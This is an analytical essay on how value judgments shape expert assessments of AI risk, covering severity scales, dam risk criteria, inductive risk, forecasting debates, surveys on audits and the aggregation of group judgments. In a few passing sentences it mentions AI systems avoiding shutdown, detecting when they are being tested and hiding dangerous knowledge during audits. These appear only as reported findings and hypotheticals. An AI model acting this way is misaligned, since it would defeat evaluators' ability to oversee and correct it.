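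The U.S. Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates every year. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central estimate as $14.1 million. The transport figure is 142 times the $100,000 per death implied by the threshold for catastrophe. At $14.2 million each, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $14.2 trillion, and a loss of $100 billion to about 7,000 deaths. A minister who hears "catastrophe" and pictures a million deaths may therefore be picturing something far worse than the panellists had in mind.

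The official figures also contain value judgments. They come from what Americans will pay to reduce small risks, and people with less money can pay less. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance that had valued children's lives more highly than adults', citing weak evidence and "the appearance of improperly inflating benefits". Evidence of what parents pay to protect their children cannot establish whether a regulator should value a child's life more highly than an adult's.

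Declining to put a price on a harm is still a value judgment. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on some health effects of ozone and fine particles because the estimates were too uncertain. *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) points out that this effectively gave them no monetary value in the agency's analysis.

### The same forecast with different ratings

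Two experts can agree about what will happen and still rate it differently on the severity scale. Suppose both see a 20% chance that by 2030 some government will use AI to watch everything its citizens do, and both expect nobody to die as a result. The scale lists a total surveillance state as catastrophic under privacy, but the same event is negligible under physical harm. The published scale has no rule for combining these areas, so the experts can reach different overall ratings by weighing them differently.

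One expert judges the outcome by its worst area and puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. The other rates it only severe, because they don't think it is as bad as a million deaths, and so puts the probability of catastrophe at 0%. If half a panel reasoned each way, the average would be 10%, the level that Saeri and colleagues used for their headline count.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify. They also note that the harms listed at each level may not be equally severe, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. In that case the scale understates lock-in relative to deaths, just as it understates deaths relative to money, and moving one threshold would not correct both.

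The researchers' draft scale set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but they raised it to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change sensibly kept ordinary losses out of the top level, but it left a gap in the scale. A $50 billion loss falls between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a panellist who expected one had to round up or down.

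Other studies have used a much higher threshold for catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required at least 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues report its estimates for 2030 as between 0.01% and 0.35%. Their own figures are 10% to 20%, partly because they define catastrophe differently.

One proposal is a separate Delphi study to reach consensus on a better scale. Such a study could establish how specialists in AI risk weigh money against lives and political freedom, but not that those weights are right. Other people might reasonably choose different ones.

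### From 10% to "intolerable"

Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for governing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". In their conclusion, "many" becomes "most", and on MIT's page about the study it becomes "most established". The paper cites two documents to support this claim, both about American dams.

One of these is the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022). The bureau is the federal agency responsible for 360 of the larger dams and dikes in the western United States. Its guidelines compare a dam's yearly chance of failure with a limit that depends on how many people would die:

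- If a failure would kill up to ten people, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year.
- Above ten deaths, the limit falls in proportion, so it is 1 in 100,000 for a failure that would kill 100.
- From 1,000 deaths upwards, it stays at 1 in a million.

A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. This is roughly 20,000 times the bureau's limit for an event that would kill a million people, so Saeri and colleagues have a strong case on the numbers alone.

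However, the bureau does not use its limits the way the argument requires. It says the limits "do not make any broader claims about what failure threshold is tolerable" and apply only to its own dams. Exceeding a limit does not automatically lead to action, because the bureau regards both the risk estimates and the limits as inexact. Its engineers must write a case that considers the dam's design and condition, and this case can justify leaving the dam's risk above the limit for the time being. When confidence in an estimate is low, the bureau advises improving the estimate first. Since the AI panel disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, applying the dam guidelines to AI might mean doing more research first.

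The limits also cover only deaths, so they set no standard for a catastrophe that consists of a $100 billion loss. Because the panellists weren't asked which kind of catastrophe they had in mind, nobody can work out how much of the 10% the guidelines would apply to.

Regulators set limits like these by weighing risks against benefits and costs. The bureau justifies its limit of 1 in 10,000 by comparing it with the average American's chance of dying in a given year from any cause, which is about 90 times higher. It sets no limit stricter than 1 in a million because it thinks spending more on a dam that safe would bring too little benefit. Officials can use statistics to compare the limits with everyday risks, but they still had to decide how much extra risk people living below a dam should bear.

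The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) makes the value judgment explicit with the question of whether society is willing to live with a risk to secure the benefits of the dam or levee. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *National Dam Safety Program* describes tolerability as "a matter of policy" that will vary from state to state.

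Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed an influential account of tolerable risk for nuclear power in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, written by a working group that its own director general chaired. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers industrial sites where major accidents could happen, HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely "societal" risk, the risk of an accident that harms many people at once. This policy shows that a regulator can have criteria for a risk without making anyone meet them, although MIT's page says that an intolerable risk triggers "mandatory mitigation requirements".

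Hardly anyone who believed there was a 10% chance of a million deaths within five years would accept that risk, even without consulting a dam manual. This is still a value judgment, even if nearly everyone shares it. Far fewer people would agree on whether to accept a 10% chance of losing $100 billion to a technology that might bring much larger gains, and the study did not ask its panel about benefits.

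### How much evidence is enough

Values can also enter when a panel decides whether to accept a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner set out the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
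4. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.
6. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would demand much better evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

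For a yes-or-no verdict, the argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a panel has to decide whether to call an AI model dangerous, meaning that it would substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Let M be the harm from missing a real danger and F the harm from a false alarm. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, calling it dangerous has the lower expected harm when

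p > F / (F + M).

If missing a danger and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a danger is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Suppose every member of the panel puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 20%. Those who think a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm will call the model dangerous, and those who think the two mistakes are equally bad will not. If 60% of the panel votes "dangerous", the split comes from disagreement about how bad each mistake would be, though a newspaper may report it as disagreement about what the model can do.

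Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such choices arise well before scientists reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists had to decide which slides of rat livers showed tumours. When other pathologists later re-examined the slides from one study, they counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who treats doubtful slides as tumours will miss fewer real cancers but raise more false alarms.

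Panels that assess AI models face the same choice when they read test transcripts. If a model clearly gives dangerous help in 10 of 100 transcripts and arguably does so in another 20, the panel could report a rate anywhere from 10% to 30%. A panelist has a reason to count the doubtful cases if they fear missing a danger, and to leave them out if they fear a needless ban.

Douglas later argued that experts may use values to decide how much evidence to demand, but not as a substitute for evidence. A panellist who wants a model on the market, for example, should not treat that wish as a reason to think the model is safe.

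### Whether experts can leave the values to others

Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. One claim may also be relevant to many decisions in which mistakes have very different consequences, so no single threshold could suit them all. On this view, the panel should report 20% and not vote on the word "dangerous". A company deciding whether to release the model and a hospital deciding whether to use it for appointment letters could then apply different thresholds.

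Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who says the probability is 20% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 20%. This is not very convincing, because a person can be 20% confident of something without accepting a theory about their own confidence. Douglas's objection is harder to answer, because the panel's 20% depends partly on how its members counted the doubtful transcripts. Publishing the rate with and without those transcripts would help, although somebody would still have to decide which ones are doubtful.

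Values also entered Saeri and colleagues' study, even though its panellists gave probabilities instead of voting on whether AI was dangerous. The probabilities were for a "catastrophe", a category that already depended on comparing deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. Separate probabilities for a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and the end of free elections would have come closer to what Jeffrey wanted, because readers could then have weighed the outcomes themselves.

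*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raises a different problem, which is that a single probability hides how much is unknown. In its example, one side of a die definitely has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET would report both figures, because ignorance contributes more than randomness to uncertainty about AI. This is more honest than giving a single number, but someone whose threshold for acting lies between the two figures still has to decide how cautious to be about what nobody knows.

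Gregor Betz argued in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can give value-free advice by hedging their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. The panel might report that the model gave clear instructions in 10 of 100 tests, that it might do so more often for a skilled user, and that members' estimates of the danger run from 2% to 40%. Nobody needs to weigh the consequences of a mistake before accepting a statement like that, just as nobody does before accepting that Paris is in France.

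His critics reply that scientists also have to decide how much to hedge. An estimate of "between 0% and 100%" is certainly true but useless. A narrower range is more useful but more likely to be wrong, so choosing one involves weighing the same two kinds of mistake. Readers also tend to drop the hedges when they repeat a finding.

Betz is probably right about most of what such a panel would write. Careful wording can reduce the influence of values on test results and ranges until it rarely matters. His approach works less well when someone needs a one-word answer, for example because a law allows a government to block "dangerous" models. A panel that has to give one can at least publish its probability and threshold too, so that people who would weigh the mistakes differently can work out their own answer.

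### A test for sorting disagreements

To find out whether a dispute is about facts or values, one can ask whether the parties would still disagree if they agreed on every forecast. The forecasts have to cover the size of the danger and the good and bad effects of each option. They also have to describe outcomes in plain terms such as deaths and delays, since agreement on the chance of a "catastrophe" could hide a difference in values.

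Suppose two panellists are discussing whether to delay a model's release. One puts the chance of a specified accident at 10% and the other at 1%, and they agree about everything else. Each would support a delay if the chance were above a personal threshold. The table shows what would happen if both accepted the higher forecast, and if both accepted the lower one.

| Thresholds for supporting a delay | If both accept 10% | If both accept 1% | What divides them |
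|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | Both support it | Neither does | Facts |
| 0.5% and 20% | They disagree | They disagree | Values |
| 5% (the worried one) and 20% | They disagree | Neither does | Facts and values |
| 0.5% and 0.5% | Both support it | Both support it | Nothing that affects the delay |

The third row shows why it is worth trying both forecasts. Good evidence that the accident is unlikely will end the panellists' dispute, but equally good evidence that it is likely will leave them arguing about values. In the last row, they could argue for months over whether the probability is 10% or 1% without changing their recommendations.

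Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction about their own results. They describe disagreement over who is vulnerable to AI risks as largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle resolve it, and disagreement over who is responsible as largely normative, because it depends on values. For example, they say that whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm caused by interactions among many AI systems depends on how one weighs direct against distant causes.

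The definitions the panel received only partly support this. Vulnerability included how much an actor would be harmed, so panellists had to compare different kinds of harm. Two of them could agree that an AI failure would cost a developer $1 billion and expose the medical records of 10,000 users, yet disagree about who was more vulnerable. But two of the three parts of responsibility, an actor's ability to reduce a risk and its contribution to the harm, are mostly matters of fact. If panellists disagreed about whether a supplier of computing power could detect dangerous interactions between its customers' systems, engineers could investigate.

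The researchers are probably right that obligations depend more on values than exposure does, but their combined ratings cannot show how much of the disagreement came from values.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagree about AI risk. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what evidence would change their minds. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues reported the experiment in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

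The institute recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts on the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in effective altruism had suggested the concerned experts. The institute chose both groups for their opinions, so the results don't show how common those opinions are. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

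Participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to outside events, namely the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

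Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. To see how a crux can narrow a gap, suppose a concerned forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both await a test result.

| | Chance that the AI passes | Forecast if it passes | Forecast if it fails |
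|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Gap between them | | 20 points | 20 points |

The gap shrinks from 24 points to 20 whatever the result, because the person who finds the result more surprising revises their estimate more. If both had assigned the same probability to a pass, the result would not bring them closer on average.

Of the questions the researchers examined, the one that would narrow the gap most was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. None of the short-term questions they examined explained most of the disagreement.

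Changing the outcome and the period made much more difference. The institute also asked how likely AI was to do severe harm over the next thousand years, where severe harm could mean extinction, a halving of the population or very low average well-being. The median forecast was 30% among sceptics and 40% among concerned participants, whereas for existential catastrophe by 2100 the concerned median had been more than 160 times the sceptical one. Nobody can check a forecast for the next thousand years, so the agreement is poor evidence that either figure is right. But it shows that the size of a disagreement depends heavily on which harms the organisers ask about and over what period, and deciding which harms deserve attention is partly a value judgment.

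Some participants' policy views also differed less than their forecasts. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Settling the probability would not have changed the response this sceptic wanted, but it would have mattered much more to anyone who demanded strong action at 25% and none at 1%.

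### Calling a factual dispute a clash of values

Eight weeks of argument did not settle the disagreement between the two groups, and the researchers found that their worldviews differed. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Concerned participants also trusted long theoretical arguments more. These are differences over how to predict the future, not over values. How soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop harmful goals and how well society will respond are factual questions, even if nobody can answer them by 2030.

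People often fail to persuade their opponents in ordinary scientific disputes too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars said that someone had changed their beliefs during their adversarial collaboration, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each side had learned when its theory applied. Many of these disputes concerned questions that experiments could address, so failure to reach agreement is weak evidence that a dispute is about values.

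People who mistake a factual dispute for one about values may stop looking for evidence that could settle it. Suppose a company and a campaign group are arguing about compulsory audits. The company says the campaigners don't care about innovation, and the campaigners say the company doesn't care about safety. But they actually disagree about how long an audit would delay each product. The company expects six months and the campaigners expect two weeks, and both would accept a month. Auditing a few models and timing the work could settle the dispute, but neither side will propose this while it believes the other has the wrong priorities.

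## Agreement on what should be done about AI

Anyone who recommends outside audits of AI models has judged whether the audits would work, whether enough people could carry them out, what they would cost, who would pay, and whether the benefits would justify the cost. Someone who answers a survey item beginning "AI companies should" has to combine all five judgments in one reply.

### The parts of a recommendation

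Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would do $500 million of damage. With invented figures, the five questions about an audit might have these answers:

- Would it work? An audit would find the flaw 40% of the time, and the developer would then fix it.
- Is it feasible? Qualified auditors can examine 50 models a year, but developers release 80.
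- What does it cost? The auditors charge $2 million, and each week of delay costs the developer another $1.5 million.
- Who pays? The developer pays for everything, while most of the people the flaw would harm are not its customers.
- Is it worth it? The audit prevents an average of $10 million of damage (5% of 40% of $500 million). It costs $8 million if the delay lasts four weeks and $11 million if it lasts six.

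The audit is therefore worth its cost with a four-week delay but not with a six-week one, if a dollar of damage counts the same as a dollar of lost sales. Someone who gives more weight to victims who never agreed to the risk would accept a longer delay. If the government paid the auditors, the total cost would be the same, but the developer might stop objecting.

The next table shows how four people might respond to the statement that developers should commission outside audits.

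| Respondent | Share of serious flaws audits would catch | View of the cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 60% | Worth paying | Agree |
| Campaigner | 10% | Worth paying, because audits make developers keep records | Agree |
| Founder of a small company | 60% | Too high for small companies | Disagree |
| Economist | 10% | Too high for what audits catch | Disagree |

A survey would show that half of them support audits, but not that the engineer agrees with the founder about how well audits work and disagrees sharply with the campaigner.

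### Near-unanimous support in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts about 50 practices for "AGI labs", meaning companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build artificial general intelligence. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. Fifty of them (98%) agreed somewhat or strongly that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", and one disagreed. Across the whole survey, only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were disagreements.

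The statement omits most of what a company or a legislature would have to decide, including which models count as powerful, what the auditors may inspect, who chooses them, and what happens if a model fails. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract wording probably raised agreement. They also note that they didn't ask respondents for their reasons, and that some may have thought the practices should start immediately and others only as artificial general intelligence approaches. They regard the high agreement as "a feature, not a bug", because others can now work out the details of practices that have broad support. That is a fair use of the result, but agreement might not stay at 98% once the details were specified.

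All 50 statements recommended some form of caution or openness, and respondents never had to choose one over another. Someone inclined to approve of anything that sounds responsible would have answered much like someone who had thought hard about each practice. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, and respondents rated about 45 statements on average, so they probably spent around 15 seconds on each statement.

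Support varied by proposal, however. On a scale from −2 to 2, it averaged 1.8 for audits of models, 1.3 for outside audits of a company's governance, and only 0.6 for the statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones. That last statement also drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%. It could stop a company from selling its best product, so the cost was obvious. Respondents might also have supported audits less strongly if the statement had mentioned a six-week delay.

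Company staff agreed most, averaging 1.54 across all the statements, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, even though the practices would constrain their own employers. But staff were partly endorsing their employers' policies, because the researchers had taken some of the 50 practices from what the companies already did or planned to do.

The company staff were also less enthusiastic when a statement involved the government. Their average score for notifying a state body before deploying a powerful model was 0.5, while respondents from civil society averaged 1.0 and academics 1.5. Yet the staff were the most willing of the three groups to let researchers from rival labs scrutinise their models. None of the differences on single statements was statistically significant, because the groups were small (25 company staff, 13 academics and 13 people from civil society).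 Still, the differences are a reason not to treat the staff's support for audits as support for a law requiring them.

### Mandatory audits in a RAND study

A 2024 survey of 76 experts asked separately about effectiveness and technical feasibility. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that outside audits before deployment would be effective. This range shows that experts expect audits to work better against some risks than others, which a single figure for support would hide. At least 91% thought each measure in the survey was technically feasible, but a measure can be technically feasible even if no legislature would pass it or no one would fund it.

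Audits did much worse in RAND's Delphi study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026). In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy answered three rounds of questions about whether 11 categories of legal and policy measures could give developers incentives that would make a catastrophe less likely. The experts were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible.

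The experts considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising options. They preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. By the last round they had become more sceptical that most categories of options were feasible, though changes between rounds can reflect group pressure as well as good arguments.

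| Survey | Panel | What the panel judged | Result for outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 51 experts, about half from AI companies | Whether AGI labs should commission them | 98% agreed |
| Survey of 76 experts, 2024 | Experts on several kinds of risk | Whether they would be effective, and whether they were technically feasible | 62% to 87% for effectiveness, at least 91% for feasibility |
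| Romanosky and colleagues, early 2025 | 24 US-based experts | Whether making them mandatory was a desirable and feasible way to prevent catastrophe | Among the least promising |

The change in the question probably explains much of the contrast between 2023 and 2025. A person can consistently think that companies should hire auditors and that the law should not force them to. The 2023 survey contains some evidence that involving the government lowers support. Respondents gave audits 1.8, but gave only 1.1 to registering large training runs with a state body and 0.9 to notifying one before deployment. Schuett and colleagues suspected that respondents were unsure which state body would be appropriate for registration.

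The panels also differed. In 2023 the researchers chose people largely for their work on the safety and governance of advanced AI, many of whom worked for the companies in question. RAND's panel had expertise in technology and policy, and its members may have thought more about how a regulator would enforce an audit or how a company would fight one in court.

US politics must have affected the result too. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, while the study was under way, and the panel thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. An election could prove this political forecast wrong without changing how well audits work. But politics is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the panel also doubted that most of the measures were desirable.

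The question, the panel and the political situation all changed at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers could randomly ask half of a panel whether companies should commission audits, and the other half whether the law should require companies to do so. Any large gap between the halves would come from the wording. All the panelists could then estimate separately how many flaws an audit would catch and how likely Congress is to require one. Asking a European panel the same questions would show how far the answers depend on the country.

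### Policies that experts want but do not expect

In the Policy Delphi by Ojanen and colleagues, what the European experts wanted often differed widely from what they expected. The table gives the share of panellists who chose one of the top two answers when rating how desirable and how likely each development was.

| Development | Desirable | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties or international bodies provide robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 86% | 28% |
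| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 0% | 81% |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies and skilled workers abroad | 5% | 19% |

Advocates and opponents of global AI governance could each cite an accurate figure for their side, because 86% of experts want it but only 28% expect it.

When experts predict that a policy will not be adopted, they can help cause that outcome, because legislators may drop a bill that a panel gave no chance. A low feasibility rating is therefore a poor reason to abandon a policy unless the obstacle is one that legislators cannot change, such as a technical limit.

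The same panel gave a different impression when it had to rank priorities for AI governance. Citizen participation came last, although several panellists stressed its importance in comments. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility may have led panellists to put technical regulation first. Ranking also requires trade-offs, because moving one priority up pushes another down, whereas respondents to the 2023 survey could approve of all 50 practices.

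The panel included almost no one from industry. Two of the 22 respondents in the first round worked in business, and one of the 19 in the second. In the second round, 80% disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. If five more people from industry had answered and all had favoured self-regulation, the share who disagreed would have fallen below two thirds. They might not all have favoured it, given how readily company staff endorsed safety practices in the 2023 survey. They would also have known more about the cost of compliance, though they would have had a reason to exaggerate it.

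The question about self-regulation also grouped together industry standards, codes of practice and conformity assessments, which are checks that a product meets legal requirements. An outside body can carry out a conformity assessment, so a panellist who trusted outside inspectors but not voluntary codes had no accurate way to answer. One respondent rejected self-regulation because of events in Britain, where developers had promised early access to their models for testing and had not provided it. That is evidence about voluntary promises, but it is little evidence about industry standards or conformity assessments.

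### Audits three years later

When Schuett and colleagues ran their survey, the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. OpenAI had announced that it planned to commission outside audits of its models, but the researchers found no similar statements from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

By July 2026, AI regulations and companies' own commitments required developers to identify and assess risks, and decisions about releasing a model depended on the results, according to Casper and Mindermann (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the AI Act and the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A duty to assess risks falls short of the outside audits that 98% of the 2023 respondents endorsed, because a company can do the assessment itself.

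Casper and Mindermann describe third-party audits as an emerging pillar of AI risk management but call the auditing field "still immature". Specialists have not yet agreed on how auditors should scope, conduct and report an audit. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The 2023 statement did not address much of what remains unsettled, so the near-unanimous support for it did little to resolve the hard questions.

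### Majorities for the reasons but not for the measure

A panel that asks about each part of a recommendation separately creates a different problem if it reports only the majority view on each part. Suppose three experts agree that the government should require audits if AI models pose a serious risk and audits would detect it, but not otherwise.

| | The risk is serious | Audits would detect it | Require audits |
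|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the panel consider the risk serious, and most think audits would detect it, but only Expert A wants audits to be compulsory. A minister who read only the first two findings would naturally conclude that the panel wanted compulsory audits. Each of the three experts is consistent, even though the panel as a whole accepts, by majority, both reasons for compulsory audits and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

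Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give the same pattern for a court with three judges. Two judges find that there was a contract and two find that the defendant broke it, but only one finds both and would hold the defendant liable. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that replacing majority voting with another rule would not remove it. No rule can guarantee consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it meets three conditions:

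1. It works for every consistent set of individual opinions.
2. It gives every member equal weight.
3. It decides each question only from the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for all the questions.

A panel can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the reasons and drawing the conclusion from them, or by voting only on the conclusion. The two methods can produce opposite recommendations, as they would for these three experts.

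Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose 51 experts each have a 60% chance of being right about each reason, and all their errors are independent. If the risk is serious and audits would detect it, the majority vote on each reason will be correct in both cases roughly 86% of the time, so a panel that votes on the reasons will usually recommend the law. A direct vote on the law would pass only about 2% of the time, because an expert has to be right about both reasons to support it, and the chance of that is 36% (60% of 60%).

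If the risk is serious but audits would not detect it, voting on the reasons would wrongly favour the law about 7% of the time, while a direct vote on the law would almost never do so. Voting on the reasons therefore makes a needless law more likely, but a direct vote makes the panel more likely to reject a useful one. Organisers should choose a procedure before they see the answers, since afterwards they could pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

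The more parts a proposal has, the fewer people may accept all of them, even when each part has strong support. Suppose 80% of a panel answers each of the five questions about an audit favourably. If a different fifth of the panel objects each time, nobody accepts all five. In general, the share that accepts every part can be as high as the support for the least popular part. It can be as low as 100% minus the sum of the shares that reject each part, or zero if that sum is above 100%. With 95% support for each of five parts, at least 75% must accept them all.

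In the 2024 survey, for the risk against which experts had least confidence in audits, 62% considered them effective and at least 91% considered them technically feasible. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53%, a narrow majority, must have held both views.

It also limits what the 2023 survey can establish about a package of all 50 practices. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice, so the average respondent did not agree with about seven of them. All but one of the practices had majority support, but possibly no respondent supported all 50. Researchers can find out whether people support a package by publishing how many respondents gave each combination of answers, or by asking about the package directly.

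### The same measure for different reasons

In the discursive dilemma, the experts needed two reasons to support audits. When any one of several reasons is enough, a panel can agree unanimously on a measure even though only a minority of its members accepts each argument for it.

| | Audits would catch help with weapons | Audits would catch discrimination | Audits would reassure customers | Require audits |
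|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons specialist | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Civil rights lawyer | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Insurer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended this kind of agreement. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he observed that people in legal disputes often agree on an outcome, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to a more specific question. He considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show respect for one another.

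The three supporters of audits have a good case for acting without settling their differences, because the government can decide whether to require audits without a shared theory of what makes AI dangerous. The combined case for audits may also be stronger than any single argument for them. If each of the three reasons has an independent 50% chance of being sound, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one is.

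That advantage disappears if the reasons conflict. One person may support audits expecting them to slow the industry down, while another expects them to reassure customers and speed up sales. They can't both be right about the overall effect, so one of them is supporting a measure that will do the opposite of what they want.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers focused on present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those worried about much more capable future systems. Both groups could, for instance, support limits on military AI or measures against disinformation while still disagreeing about which dangers matter most. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a theoretical dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

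Stix and Maas assume that experts influence policy more when they present a united front, and they cite historical examples in support. By the 1960s, a community of technical and social scientists had formed to oppose missile defence systems. Its members largely agreed on concrete policy goals and persuaded key officials, which helped make the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 possible. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and arguably lost a chance to influence how governments handled their field. These examples make the assumption plausible, but Stix and Maas chose them to illustrate it, and a united community can be just as influential when it is wrong.

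Stix and Maas also explain that the parties to such an agreement may not know when it will break down, because they have not examined their differences. Suppose models learn to recognise audits and hide their knowledge of weapons during them. The weapons specialist might then oppose audits because a pass would create false confidence, while the lawyer and the insurer would see no reason to change their minds. A panel could prepare for this by asking its members what would make them withdraw their support.

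The agreement on audits might break down before anyone drafts the law. The weapons specialist wants testers with security clearance to spend weeks with a model before its release. The civil rights lawyer wants data on how the model treats people after its release, and the insurer wants a certificate that customers can understand. If the budget covers only one of these, the three will compete for the money.

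Acting early can also end a useful conversation, and two groups that settle on one policy may never discover that both would have preferred another. An agreement can also be so vague that it requires nothing. Stix and Maas contrast the principle that developers should ensure responsible development with a certification scheme that specifies safety tests a company can pass or fail. Almost anyone can accept the principle, including people who would oppose every scheme for applying it.

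Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, is more favourable to vague agreements. People who disagree about particular cases can still agree on abstract formulas such as freedom of speech, and he thinks such formulas are crucial to writing a constitution. But countries with constitutions usually have courts to decide what the formulas mean in particular cases. The statement that AI companies should commission audits will need a similar way to settle disputes, or each company can decide for itself what counts as an audit.

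### Agreement on what to study

Experts can agree that a question deserves research while disagreeing about the answer. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists audit techniques and benchmarks first among its topics in risk assessment. Experts might support that research because they trust audits and want to improve them, or because they distrust audits and want to expose their faults. A government can infer from the topic's place on the list that audits matter, but not that they work.

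The 2026 edition has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of government institutes and competing AI companies. Casper and Mindermann describe it as "a scientific consensus on technical AI safety research priorities, not a policy document", and they exclude AI policy research from its scope. Citing it as international support for compulsory audits would misuse it.

The contributors could agree partly because the report emphasises areas of mutual interest, where rivals lose little by cooperating. Casper and Mindermann compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. A rule that delayed one company's product and not another's would be much harder to agree on. So the contributors' broad agreement is weak evidence that they could agree on regulation.

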